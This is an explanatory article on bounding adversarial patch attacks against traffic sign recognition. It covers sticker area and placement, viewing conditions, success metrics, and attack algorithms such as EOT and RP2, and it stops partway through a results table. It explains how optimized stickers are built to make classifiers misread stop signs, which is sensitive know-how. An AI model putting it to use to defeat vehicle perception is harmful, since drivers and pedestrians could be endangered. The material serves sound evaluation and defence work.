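# Bounding adversarial patches and stickers on traffic signs: area, placement, number and colour

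## What does it mean to set bounds on a patch attack against a traffic sign?

Traffic sign recognition systems read road signs from a car's camera, to inform the driver or to guide the software that controls the car. An adversarial patch is a printed sticker whose pattern or position makes such a system misread a sign or miss it altogether. Whether a system resists these stickers depends on which stickers are allowed, since nobody expects it to read a stop sign that is completely covered. Setting bounds on the attack means specifying how large the stickers may be, where on the sign they may go, how many there may be, and what colours and materials they may use.

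### How a car reads a sign

Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund divide sign-reading software into a detection stage, which finds the signs in the image, and a classification stage, which works out what each one means. A third stage can track a sign from frame to frame. Neural networks now do nearly all of this work. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found evidence of camera-based sign reading at at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States. A sticker can keep the detector from finding the sign or change the label that the classifier gives it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out that only the camera can read a sign, so a laser scanner cannot correct either error.

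Most experiments draw on a few public collections of images. UCSD's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* holds 7,855 labelled examples of 47 types of US sign. The GTSRB benchmark, described in *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), holds 51,840 images of German signs in 43 classes. Each image is cropped closely around one sign, so theAI models can use the set only for classification. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) covers 100,000 images of street scenes from all over the world and more than 300 classes of sign.

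### What a patch changes and what it leaves alone

Much of the early research on fooling image models dealt with changes too faint for people to notice. The attacker could alter every pixel of the image, but each by only a tiny amount. If x is the clean image and x′ the altered one, the rule is

x′ = x + δ, with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel,

where ε is a small number that limits the change.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped that limit and replaced part of the image outright. Write F for the sticker's footprint (1 for pixels under the sticker, 0 elsewhere) and p for whatever the attacker prints on it. Then

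x′ = (1 − F) · x + F · p.

The attacker can put any content inside the patch's footprint but can't change anything outside it. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used an attack algorithm they named Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) to put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier then read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit.

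The formulas show why the two kinds of attack need different limits. A faint change can spread over the whole image because ε limits its strength everywhere. A patch has no ε, so the only limits on it are F and any restriction on the colours in p.

Without limits on the patch, asking whether an attack can succeed has no useful answer. A sticker over the whole sign always succeeds because it hides the sign, and one much smaller than a pixel of the camera image never does because the sensor averages it into the surrounding colour. One pixel can span about 5 cm of the sign, as when a stop sign 76 cm wide appears 15 pixels across, the size of the smallest signs in GTSRB.

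Between these extremes, larger patches do more harm. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports that an undefended sign classifier's accuracy fell from 98.38% with no patch to 75.87% when the attacked region took up 5%, and to 22.47% at 25%. Without a stated patch size, the claim that a classifier "resists adversarial patches" could describe almost any of these results.

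### The allowed set

A threat model is a description of what an attacker knows and can do. The allowed set is the set of all patches that the threat model permits. Five parameters define this set.

Area is the total size of the stickers, usually given as an area fraction, which is that total divided by some reference area. The natural reference for a road sign is the sign face, its front surface without post or background, and an area fraction with no further label refers to that. Placement is given as a mask, a map of the sign face with 1 wherever a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere. Number is the count of separate stickers, which matters because two small stickers can reach parts of a sign that one sticker of the same total area cannot. Limits on colour and material restrict what the attacker can print and what they can print it on.

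Bounds on a patch attack need to specify more than area, because patches of the same size can have very different success rates depending on where they are placed. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), patches covering about 2% of an image fooled a classifier on 27% of images when a segmentation model guided the placement, 18% when the placement was random, and 14% when the positions were fixed. The images were everyday photographs rather than road signs, so the exact gaps may not carry over.

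*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) defines the full set of allowed attacks as one square patch covering 2.4% of the image's pixels, at any location and in any colours. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the patch is 5 by 5. The definition doesn't specify a material because all the patches are digital. The 2.4% is a share of the whole image, not of the sign face. GTSRB images include a margin around the sign, so a patch that lands on the face covers more than 2.4% of it. The patch may also land on the background, where a sticker on the sign could never be.

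A system resists an allowed set of patches if no patch in the set succeeds. An ordinary experiment cannot establish this, because it uses an attack algorithm to search the set, and if the algorithm finds no successful patch, a better search still might. Some defences come with a proof instead, and their designers report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which no patch in the set can change the correct answer.

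### Test conditions and the pass criterion

The allowed set is often confused with the test conditions and the pass criterion. Test conditions are the circumstances in which the camera sees the sign, chiefly distance, angle and light. The pass criterion is the rule for deciding, from the camera system's responses, whether the system passes. The attacker chooses a patch from the allowed set but doesn't control the distances or weather, and the tester decides what counts as failure.

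The same sticker can succeed or fail depending on the viewing conditions. In an outdoor test for *AdROD* (2026), a car drove from 20 metres away towards a stop sign carrying a printed patch. Against an undefended detector, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. Its success rate was 0.78 between 12 and 8 metres, 1.00 between 8 and 4, and 0.46 at closer range. Anyone testing only from 15 metres would have concluded that the detector resisted the patch. Eykholt and colleagues found a smaller difference between test conditions. Their classifier misread the stickered stop sign as a speed limit sign in all 15 combinations of distance and angle that they photographed, but in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car.

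Pass criteria can differ by even more. Most studies count single images, but a car captures many images of a sign as it approaches. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign from such a system, a patch has to work at every moment when the system could otherwise detect the sign. If there are ten such moments and the patch works 90% of the time at each, independently, it hides the sign on only about 35% of approaches (0.9¹⁰). Real frames are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but Wang and colleagues also report large drops. Some attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% by the older measures fell to 6.6% or less once they took the memory into account. The *AdROD* figures also look different in this light, because a car with this kind of memory would probably have stored the stop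 sign before the patch began to work.

A small experiment in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) illustrates all three elements. The stickers were two horizontal bars, printed on paper, that covered about 19% of a 35 mph speed limit sign. The camera stood at four distances between 76 and 458 cm. To pass, a network had to name the sign correctly from a single photograph. Four ordinary networks succeeded in 6 of 16 cases, and the same four succeeded in 12 of 16 with the proposed defence. The improvement is encouraging, but a car at 35 mph covers the longest of those distances in about 0.3 seconds, so the test leaves out most of the range at which a car would need to read the sign.

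### What the attacker knows and wants

Bounds on a patch don't determine how well an attacker can choose among the patches they allow. That depends partly on the attacker's access to the model. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the model, including its structure and parameters (the weights). In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs. An attacker without white-box access can also build a patch against another model and hope that it transfers to the target, which is how the 19% bars were made. Surviving a transferred patch is an easier test for a defence than surviving a patch made against it. Eykholt and colleagues chose white-box access partly because a defence should face the strongest attacker, and partly because they thought someone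 could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's model.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong answer, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, so untargeted success is always at least as frequent. When Eykholt and colleagues cropped their photographs less carefully, the classifier they had trained on GTSRB gave the intended wrong answer 60% of the time and some wrong answer 100% of the time. The untargeted rate seems the right one to use for road safety, since a car that mistakes a stop sign for anything else may not stop.

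### Counting failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of signs that the system misses or misclassifies with the patch, counting only signs that it recognizes correctly without the patch. For a targeted attack, only the intended misclassification counts as a success. The false negative rate is the share of all signs that the detector misses or misclassifies, whatever the reason.

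*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the false negative rate can differ from the attack success rate. REAP is a benchmark that renders patches onto 14,651 signs in Mapillary street images. In its simplified version, which groups signs by shape and size, a widely used detector, Faster R-CNN, had a false negative rate of 20.2% with no patch. With a 10-by-10-inch patch, the false negative rate was 50.5%, while the attack success rate was 39.2%. The 50.5% alone overstates the patch's effect because it includes many signs that the detector would have missed anyway.

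Neither number separates the effect of the sticker's pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues counted a success only if the classifier read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. As they argued, this shows that the perturbation caused the error, but the perturbation includes the covering. Covering alone can cause serious errors with traffic signs, because the part that tells one sign from another is often a small symbol or a pair of digits in the middle. Saxena and colleagues blanked out one square, about 8% of the image, and measured the errors of a normally trained classifier. A square at the border caused about 3% error, while one over the centre raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%.

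A size-matched control separates the effect of the patch's pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. It is a sticker of the same size, in the same place, without an optimized pattern. Suppose a system reads 100 clean signs correctly but fails on 30 of them with the optimized patch, an attack success rate of 30%. If it fails on 20 with a plain grey control sticker, covering the sign accounts for 20 percentage points and the pattern for the other 10.

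How much the pattern adds to the damage varies by setting. In *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019), a plain white patch scored 0.241 on a measure of the average drop in detection, where no patch scores 0. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), control patches generally did much less harm than optimized ones, so most of the damage came from the pattern. Neither result is about traffic signs, and neither can replace a control on the sign in question.

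Subtraction can understate the pattern's effect when the grey sticker alone causes most of the failures. If the grey sticker defeats the system on 90 signs out of 100 and the optimized patch defeats it on all 100, the difference is again 10 points, although the pattern broke every remaining sign. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) identified this weakness in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, using patches inserted digitally into photographs of people. They propose counting only the cases where the grey sticker does not defeat the system. By that measure the pattern scores 10 out of 10 here. In the earlier example, 80 signs remain to be counted. If the 30 signs misread with the optimized patch include all 20 misread with the grey sticker, the pattern breaks 10 of the 80, or 12.5%. If the two groups do not overlap, it breaks 30 of the 80, or 37.5%. The totals are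 not enough to tell which figure is right, so a tester has to record the result for each sign under both stickers.

The raw success rate still matters, because missing a stop sign is just as dangerous whether a grey square or an optimized pattern covers part of it. The grey-square control helps show why the system fails. If the grey sticker alone causes most of the failures, the system needs to get better at recognizing partly covered signs, and a defence aimed at adversarial patterns would leave most of the failures in place.

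## How do attack algorithms build physical limits into the search for a patch?

To make an optimized patch, an algorithm starts from an arbitrary pattern and calculates how a small change in each pixel's colour would affect the model's output (the gradient). It then shifts every colour slightly in the direction that makes the wrong answer more likely, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Without restrictions, the result usually works only on a computer. The pattern may contain colours that no printer can reproduce and details too fine for a camera, and it may fail when the viewing angle changes slightly. Attack designers therefore build physical limits into the optimization. Anyone who tests a camera system with such an attack needs to know those limits, because a patch can fail just because the algorithm optimized it for other conditions.

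### Optimizing for many views at once

Early algorithms optimized for a single image. Given an image x, they looked for a similar image x′ that maximized log P(y* | x′), the log of the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer y*. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, point out that images made this way often stop working after a small change of viewpoint. The gradient describes each pixel's effect only at its current position, so the pattern can depend on its exact alignment with the pixel grid. Turning the sign by a few degrees blends neighbouring colours and breaks that alignment.

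In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) digitally inserted patches into everyday photographs to attack a standard image classifier to which they had white-box access. When they optimized a patch only in its upright position, it succeeded on nearly 100% of images while upright, at least for the wrong labels that were easier to produce, but its success rate dropped as soon as they rotated it.

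Athalye and colleagues proposed expectation over transformation (EOT), which maximizes an average over many views instead:

E_t [ log P(y* | t(x′)) ].

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change in brightness or camera noise, and E_t is the average over all the transformations the attacker wants the image to withstand. The original method also subtracts a penalty for how different the altered image looks, because it aimed for a change people would barely notice. A patch attack can drop that penalty and confine the change to a footprint. Brown and colleagues applied EOT to their patch.

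The algorithm can't compute this average exactly, so at each step it draws a few random transformations, computes the gradient for each and averages the gradients. This works only if it can calculate how a change in the patch affects the transformed image, which is straightforward for rotation, scaling and brightness. Athalye and colleagues extended the method to three-dimensional objects by treating rendering as one more transformation.

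They tested the two-dimensional version on 1,000 photographs, each under 1,000 random transformations. The classifier gave the chosen wrong answer 96.4% of the time on average. They also 3D-printed a toy turtle with an optimized surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. Because the printer's colours varied from one print to the next, they had included random colour errors among the transformations.

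### The sampled range is itself a limit

Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives "no guarantees" for views outside the chosen distribution. If an attacker samples only rotations of up to 20°, the resulting patch may not work at 40°.

Lennon and colleagues measured how the range of rotations or distances used to optimize a patch affects its success rate. They tested every patch over the same wide range and averaged the results. For the five wrong labels that were easiest to produce, the average success rate over a full circle of in-plane rotation was 0.08 for patches optimized only for the upright position, 0.49 for those optimized over ±45°, and 0.81 for those optimized over the full circle. Distance had a similar effect. Patches optimized at a single simulated distance averaged 0.31, and those optimized over the widest range of distances averaged 0.67.

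However, allowing rotation during optimization lowered the peak, even though it improved the overall average. For the middle five labels, widening the rotation range from ±90° to the full circle brought no gain (0.50 and 0.49). This fits with a remark by Athalye and colleagues that a wider distribution generally requires a larger perturbation. If the threat model fixes the patch's size, the attacker can't enlarge the patch to handle the extra views and probably has to accept a weaker effect at each one.

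Patches seem to fail at some viewing angles no matter which angles the attacker samples during optimization. When Lennon and colleagues turned the patch sideways, away from the camera, attack success dropped steeply at about 60° and was almost always zero by 70°, even for patches optimized over ±60°. At 60° a flat patch looks half as wide as it does from the front, and at 70° about a third as wide.

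Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, looked for the point at which a wider range of transformations stops helping. They built three-dimensional reconstructions of real scenes from photographs, inserted a fixed patch, and rendered the scene from new viewpoints. Without EOT, the patch worked from almost no view except the one it was optimized for. Mild transformations helped a little and stronger ones much more, but the strongest setting brought no consistent further gain. Geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective accounted for most of the benefit. Patches optimized only against blur and noise, or only against a lower camera resolution, had almost no effect in most views.

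Designers choose quite different ranges. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) attacks traffic sign classifiers with a patch along the sign's edge, while *Vision Transformers* (2025) studies patches against vision transformers, a type of neural network. The table gives some settings from both papers, alongside the two-dimensional ranges of Athalye and colleagues and the default ranges of Yuan and Zhang.

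| Source | Rotation in the image | Scale | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | ±22.5° | 0.9 to 1.4 | up to 0.05 added or subtracted |
| Ji and colleagues | ±15° | 0.9 to 1.1 | multiplied by 0.8 to 1.2 |
| *Vision Transformers* | ±20° | 0.25 to 1.25 | up to 0.1 added or subtracted |
| Yuan and Zhang | ±20° | 0.7 to 1.25 | multiplied by 0.75 to 1.25 |

A sign's apparent size grows by a factor of five between 50 and 10 metres, but the scale range that Ji and colleagues use spans a factor of only about 1.2. This narrow range makes some sense because a classifier usually receives a cropped image of the sign, resized to a standard size. However, resizing can't restore the detail lost at long range, and the changes they simulate (rotation, scale, brightness and contrast) don't include loss of resolution.

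*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) has a better basis for its ranges, the geometry of roads. Signs usually stand at the side of the road, about 2 metres up in Europe, so the attack samples perspective changes of ±35° in both directions. It sets the longest distance by the smallest image of the sign that the network can still classify correctly. The angle seems reasonable, because on a straight road a camera sees a sign 3.5 metres to the side of its path at 35° from 5 metres away, and at smaller angles from farther away.

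### What the camera can resolve

Distance also limits how much of a patch's pattern reaches the model. For a flat object facing the camera, the projection formula that Lennon and colleagues use gives

width in pixels = f × W / Z,

where W is the object's real width, Z its distance and f the focal length of the camera expressed in pixels. Suppose f is 2,000 pixels, which in an image 1,920 pixels wide corresponds to a field of view of about 51°. A sticker 100 mm wide then spans 2,000 × 0.1 / 50 = 4 pixels at 50 metres and 20 pixels at 10 metres.

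| Distance | 100 mm sticker | 76 cm stop sign | Width of sign covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 4 pixels | 30 pixels | 25 mm |
| 25 m | 8 pixels | 61 pixels | 12.5 mm |
| 10 m | 20 pixels | 152 pixels | 5 mm |

At 50 metres, a square sticker of this size fills about 16 pixels of the image. The camera averages the printed pattern within each pixel, so any detail finer than about 25 mm is lost. The sticker's overall colour and a few coarse blocks can still have an effect. At 10 metres it fills about 400 pixels, and a finer pattern can start to have an effect too. An attacker who wants the same sticker to work along the whole approach therefore has to find a coarse pattern that works from far away and still works up close, when the camera resolves the finer detail.

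Real conditions are often worse for the attacker than those in the table. Turning the sign 60° away from the camera halves the sticker's apparent width. If the recognition software shrinks each image to half its width before detecting signs, the effective focal length falls to 1,000 pixels and the sticker spans 2 pixels at 50 metres.

Attack algorithms can account for lost detail by including it among the EOT transformations. In their default setting, Yuan and Zhang shrink the image to as little as 60% of its original size, which removes about as much detail as moving the camera from 10 metres away to 17. Algorithms can also use a total variation penalty, which adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patterns over fine speckle.

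In a road test reported in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a car drove from 50 metres away towards a printed stop sign optimized with ShapeShifter, an older attack on object detectors. The sign fooled the car's detector at 25 and 20 metres. A stop sign at those distances would be 61 to 76 pixels wide on the camera assumed in the table. The attacker controlled the pattern of the printed sign rather than that of a small sticker, so the result doesn't show how far away a 100 mm patch would work.

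### The RP2 objective, term by term

Eykholt and colleagues combined several of these limits in RP2, which they designed for road signs. RP2 looks for the colour change δ that minimizes

λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E_i [ J( f(x_i + T_i(M · δ)), y* ) ].

M is the placement mask. Multiplying δ by M removes every change outside the permitted regions. Here f is the classifier, not the focal length.

The first term, λ‖M · δ‖, penalises how far the colours inside the mask depart from those of the original sign, and the weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term doesn't measure the area of the stickers directly, so a large region with a faint tint can be penalised less than a small one that turns red into black. For a poster of a right-turn sign, Eykholt and colleagues raised λ to keep the change subtle.

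The second term, the non-printability score (NPS), rises as the patch's colours move away from a list of printable colours.

The third term represents the attack. The loss J is small when the classifier gives the wrong answer y* that the attacker wants, and E_i averages this loss over many images x_i of the sign. Some are real photographs taken at different distances and angles and in different light. Others are produced by synthetic changes, such as random cropping and brightness adjustments.

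T_i is the alignment function, which moves the patch with the sign. If the sign is rotated by 10° in one photograph and small and off-centre in the next, T_i rotates, shrinks and shifts the patch to match. Without it, the algorithm would optimize a patch that slides across the sign from one image to the next, which a real sticker cannot do.

Eykholt and colleagues' method differs from EOT mainly in its use of real photographs. They argued that purely synthetic transformations can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues objected that collecting and preparing a large set of photographs for every attack takes a lot of work, and that the method does not extend easily to three-dimensional objects.

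More recent evidence partly supports the concern about synthetic views. Yuan and Zhang attached printed patches to seven objects, three of them road signs, and compared the photographs with a simulation that warps a flat image of the patch and pastes it in. For views from less than 1 metre away and more than 45° to the side, the simulation predicted a success rate of 59.85%, but the real patches succeeded in 0.19% of the photographs. Across all views the error was much smaller (51.72% predicted, 45.26% observed), so synthetic views are still useful, but an algorithm that relies on them may partly optimise the patch for angles from which the printed version has almost no effect.

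### How RP2 chooses the mask

Eykholt and colleagues noticed that the mask's position affected the attack's success, so they searched for a good position in two stages. They first ran the optimization with a mask covering the whole sign and penalized the size of the change using the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes at all pixels. This penalty tends to concentrate the change in a few regions. They then inspected the result, placed a smaller mask over those regions, and ran the optimization again with the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

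The L1 and L2 norms penalise small changes differently. If one pixel changes by 10 units, or a hundred pixels change by 0.1 units each, the L1 norm is 10. The L2 norm is 10 in the first case but only 1 in the second, so it penalises faint, widespread changes only lightly. L1 penalises every unit of change equally, however small the change already is, so a pixel stays exactly as it was if changing it would help the attack by less than the penalty. The pixels that do change then mark the parts of the sign to which the classifier is most sensitive. Once the mask has fixed those regions, the changes no longer need to be sparse.

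This search is a heuristic. People choose the final mask by eye from a picture, and they may also shape it to resemble graffiti. The best region for faint changes spread over a whole sign may not be the best one for a solid sticker. If a classifier withstands the RP2 patch for one mask, another mask within the same area limit may still defeat it.

### Hard limits and soft penalties

The mask in RP2 is a hard limit. M is 0 outside the permitted regions, so the finished patch cannot change any pixels there, even if doing so would help the attack. The size penalty and the NPS are soft limits, because the algorithm can accept a higher penalty when the rest of the loss falls by more. For example, if an unprintable shade of red lowers the expected loss by 0.5 and raises the NPS by 0.2, the total falls by 0.3, so the optimization moves towards that shade.

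A hard limit defines an allowed set of patches, and it's easy to check whether a given patch belongs to it. A soft penalty only discourages some colours, and the ones the algorithm produces depend on the weights, the model under attack and how long the algorithm runs. "Optimized with a printability penalty" therefore doesn't specify which colours the attacker could use. RP2's objective has no term for the material or for the number of stickers, which follows from the shape of the mask.

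A penalty with a threshold looks more like a limit but is still soft. Ji and colleagues compare the average colour of their patch with that of the surrounding area and add a penalty of max(0, ΔE − τ), where ΔE is the colour difference and τ is the threshold. The penalty is zero below the threshold and rises steadily above it, so a strong enough attack can still exceed the threshold. Because this term compares only averages, a pattern of black and white squares could match plain grey, although other terms in their objective discourage such a contrast. The edge mask that confines their patch is a hard limit, as in RP2.

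Designers often prefer penalties because they are easier to optimize. Athalye and colleagues note that a penalty restricts the search without the complex calculation needed to bring each intermediate result back within a limit. A tester can combine the two approaches by using a penalty during the search and then rejecting any finished patch that falls outside the stated limits.

Yuan and Zhang found that the soft terms weaken the attack very little. When they varied the weight of the NPS from 0 to 0.5, the patch worked over nearly the same range of distances and angles. Changing the size penalty also made hardly any difference, and a stronger total variation penalty helped the patch slightly in some views. They conclude that, of the techniques they tested, only EOT substantially widens the range of views in which a patch works.

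That conclusion needs qualifying for the NPS because the comparison took place in rendered scenes, where a colour outside the printer's range appears exactly as the algorithm specified it. Such a test can show that the penalty weakens the attack only slightly, but not how much it helps once someone prints the patch. The objects were also everyday items rather than road signs.

### What RP2 achieved in 2017

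Eykholt and colleagues tested RP2 on two small classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN had three convolutional layers and distinguished the 17 most common signs in the LISA dataset with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with US stop signs replacing the German ones, and reached 95.7% accuracy.

The stationary tests used 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and from 0° to 60°. Five were at 5 feet, and beyond 20 feet the camera always faced the sign directly. For the drive-by tests, a car approached from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 mph with a smartphone recording video, and the researchers classified every tenth frame. All the figures below are targeted success rates, which count only the cases where the classifier read a stop sign as a particular speed limit.

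| What the attacker changed | Classifier | Stationary tests | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the whole sign, with subtle changes | LISA-CNN | 100% (15 of 15) | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.67% (10 of 15) | none reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% (15 of 15) | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% (12 of 15) | 87.5% |

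The two attacks with perfect scores on LISA-CNN had very different limits on what they could change. The poster attack could change any part of the sign face, but the size penalty kept the changes faint. The sticker attack could change only the regions inside the mask, but it could turn them completely black or white.

All five failures of the graffiti stickers occurred within 10 feet of the sign. All three failures on GTSRB-CNN occurred when the camera viewed the sign at an angle. In one of those three cases, the classifier still misread the stop sign, as "keep right", so the untargeted success rate was 13 out of 15. The black and white stickers succeeded in every test, but sometimes only narrowly. At 5 feet and 45°, LISA-CNN gave the speed limit a confidence of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

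Fifteen photographs are a small sample, so each one counts for 6.7 percentage points. The experiment also left out much of what a car's software does. The researchers cropped every image by hand to match the clean images they had given RP2, so no detector had to find the sign. With less careful cropping, the targeted success rate on LISA-CNN fell to 70% and the untargeted rate to 90%. Eykholt and colleagues said it was an open question how well RP2 would work without white-box access.

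These results are little guide to the size of sticker needed to defeat a current production system, which may use larger models, its own detector and information from many frames. RP2's lasting contribution is its method of combining a mask, a printability term and an average over viewing conditions.

### Changes to the objective in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use RP2 as a test attack, as in the experiment with two printed bars in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. Newer attacks keep RP2's general structure but replace or extend individual terms.

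*TRAP* (2026), which attacks models that control robots, trains a small neural network to predict how each digital colour will look after it is printed and photographed. The attack passes the patch through this network during optimization, so the algorithm works with the colours that the camera will probably record, whereas the NPS only discourages colours that print badly. The attack also uses an explicit geometric mapping (a homography) from the flat surface to the image, which plays the same role as RP2's alignment function and accounts for perspective.

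Ji and colleagues changed both the attack term and the timing of the penalties. Their algorithm lowers the classifier's score for the correct sign without aiming for a particular wrong answer, which gives it more freedom than RP2's targeted loss. It applies the colour penalties from the start and phases in the texture penalties, which reach full weight only once the patch's colour is close to its surroundings. They found that strong texture penalties early in the search made it difficult to find any successful attack.

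The algorithm can also average over changes to the patch's surroundings. *SwitchPatch* (2025) describes a patch whose effect depends on what else is in view, and it applies random changes to the background and nearby objects as well as to the patch. The surroundings can matter for ordinary patches too. When Yuan and Zhang placed patches optimized for an object in one scene on the same type of object in other scenes, the targeted success rate fell almost to the level without any patch. Road signs are more uniform than the household objects in that test, so a patch may transfer better from one stop sign to another, but a tester can't assume that it will.

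*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) optimizes each patch against two detectors at once and reports that the patches also substantially degrade detectors not used in the optimization. This relaxes the white-box assumption, since the attacker needs full access only to the two substitute models. The attack now samples detectors as well, so a patch optimized for two of them may still fail against one that works very differently.

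## How large may the patch be, and as a fraction of what?

A placement mask fixes the area a patch may cover, but researchers measure that area in four ways: as a share of the image's pixels, of the detection box, or of the sign face, or in physical units such as inches. The same sticker can be 21% by one measure and 0.02% by another, so a limit of "10%" means little without a reference area.

### Four ways to measure a sticker

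A share of image pixels is the easiest measure to compute, and it works tolerably well for the cropped images that classifiers receive. It fails for detectors, which receive the whole street scene. If the camera assumed earlier (focal length 2,000 pixels) records images of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a stop sign 76 cm wide fills 2.4% of the image at about 6 metres and less from farther away. Under a limit of 2.4% of image pixels, an attacker could therefore cover the entire sign for almost the whole approach.

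The detection box is the upright rectangle that a detector draws around an object. An octagon seen from the front fills 83% of its box, a circle 79% and a triangle 50%. A patch with 10% of the box's area therefore covers about 12% of an octagonal sign, 13% of a round one and 20% of a triangular one.

Some researchers use the box's diagonal instead. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), which deals with patches on people, the edge of a square patch is l = c × d, where d is the diagonal and c a constant. By Pythagoras, for a box with sides a and b, the patch's share of the box is

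c² × (a/b + b/a).

With c = 0.2, the patch takes up 8% of a square box but 13% of a box three times as tall as it is wide. So the same constant lets a patch cover a larger share of the box around a standing person than of the box around a stop sign.

The patch's share of the sign face most closely reflects how much of the sign remains visible. Yuan and Zhang use this kind of measure, with a default patch covering 20% of the target object. On a 36-inch stop sign, that would be a square nearly 15 inches (37 cm) on each side.

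A patch's width ratio is easy to mistake for the fraction of the sign's area it covers. Ji and colleagues give the size of their edge patch as a width ratio, 0.04 by default. On a round sign, a ring with that ratio covers 15% of the face if the ratio is relative to the diameter, or 8% if it is relative to the radius.

If the limit is in physical units, anyone can check it with a tape measure. The sticker's physical size, together with the distance and the camera, also determines how many pixels it occupies. But physical size alone doesn't show how much of the sign is left uncovered, because the same type of sign comes in several sizes.

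### One sticker on three stop signs

A stop sign is a regular octagon, so its area is 0.828w², where w is the width between opposite sides. A 36-inch sign has a face of about 1,074 square inches, and a 24-inch sign about 477. The table gives the size of one 10-by-10-inch sticker (25 by 25 cm) on each of the four measures. The cropped image is square, and the sign is assumed to span 80% of its width. The street image comes from the camera described above.

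| Width of the stop sign | Share of sign face | Share of detection box | Share of cropped image | Share of street image at 25 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 inches (61 cm) | 21% | 17% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 36 inches (91 cm) | 9% | 8% | 5% | 0.02% |
| 48 inches (122 cm) | 5% | 4% | 3% | 0.02% |

Two 10-by-20-inch stickers have a total area equal to 37% of the 36-inch sign and 84% of the 24-inch one. They don't fit on the smaller sign. Placed edge to edge in the middle, they form a 20-inch square whose corners stick out past the octagon's sloping sides, so they cover about 80% of the sign.

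A patch size given in pixels can also be converted to a size on the sign. Saxena and colleagues allow a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, which is 2.4% of the image. If the image shows a round sign 600 mm across that spans 80% of the width, the full width corresponds to 750 mm and the patch to a square about 117 mm on a side, which covers about 4.9% of the sign face. The 80% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the sign spans only 60% of the width, the same patch corresponds to a square about 156 mm on a side and covers about 8.6% of the face.

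The sign's real size matters too. A 900 mm sign that spans 80% of the image gives the same 4.9%, but the sticker is 176 mm wide. The same pixel limit can therefore allow stickers of different sizes, even when every sign fills the same share of the image.

### Three patch sizes on 14,651 signs

Hingun and colleagues specified patches in inches for their REAP benchmark because they considered real units more informative about the threat than pixel counts. The Mapillary photographs don't record each sign's actual size, so the researchers gave each type of sign one standard size from US guidelines. For stop signs they chose 36 inches, although 24-inch and 48-inch versions also exist.

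The patch sizes in inches are therefore partly nominal. If a stop sign in a photograph is really 24 inches wide, the "10-inch" patch on it still covers 9% of the face and corresponds to a sticker of less than 7 inches. For a given type of sign, the benchmark's three patch sizes are in effect three shares of the sign face, about 9%, 19% and 37% on a stop sign.

To place a patch realistically, the software first traces the sign's outline in the photograph and finds four reference points on it. It uses these points to compute the perspective transform that maps a flat drawing of the sign onto the sign in the photograph, then applies the same transform to the patch. Triangular signs have only three corners, so they get a simpler transform. A second transform adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast to match the sign. The researchers inspected the results for 14,651 signs in 8,433 images by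 eye and corrected errors.

They also checked the method against photographs of 11 signs in four scenes, taken with and without a printed patch. The perspective transform cut the average error in the position of the patch's corners by about a third compared with only moving and scaling the patch.

The attacker in the main experiment had white-box access but had to make one patch for each type of sign from five images and apply it to all the other signs of that type. This is harder than optimizing a new patch for every photograph, and closer to what someone with printed stickers could do. The targets were three detectors: Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them; YOLOF, which does both in one pass; and DINO, which uses a transformer. The table gives their false negative rates on the 100 most common types of sign, before and after adversarial training, in which the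 detector is also trained on images that contain patches.

| Detector | No patch | 10 × 10 inches | 10 × 20 inches | Two of 10 × 20 inches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
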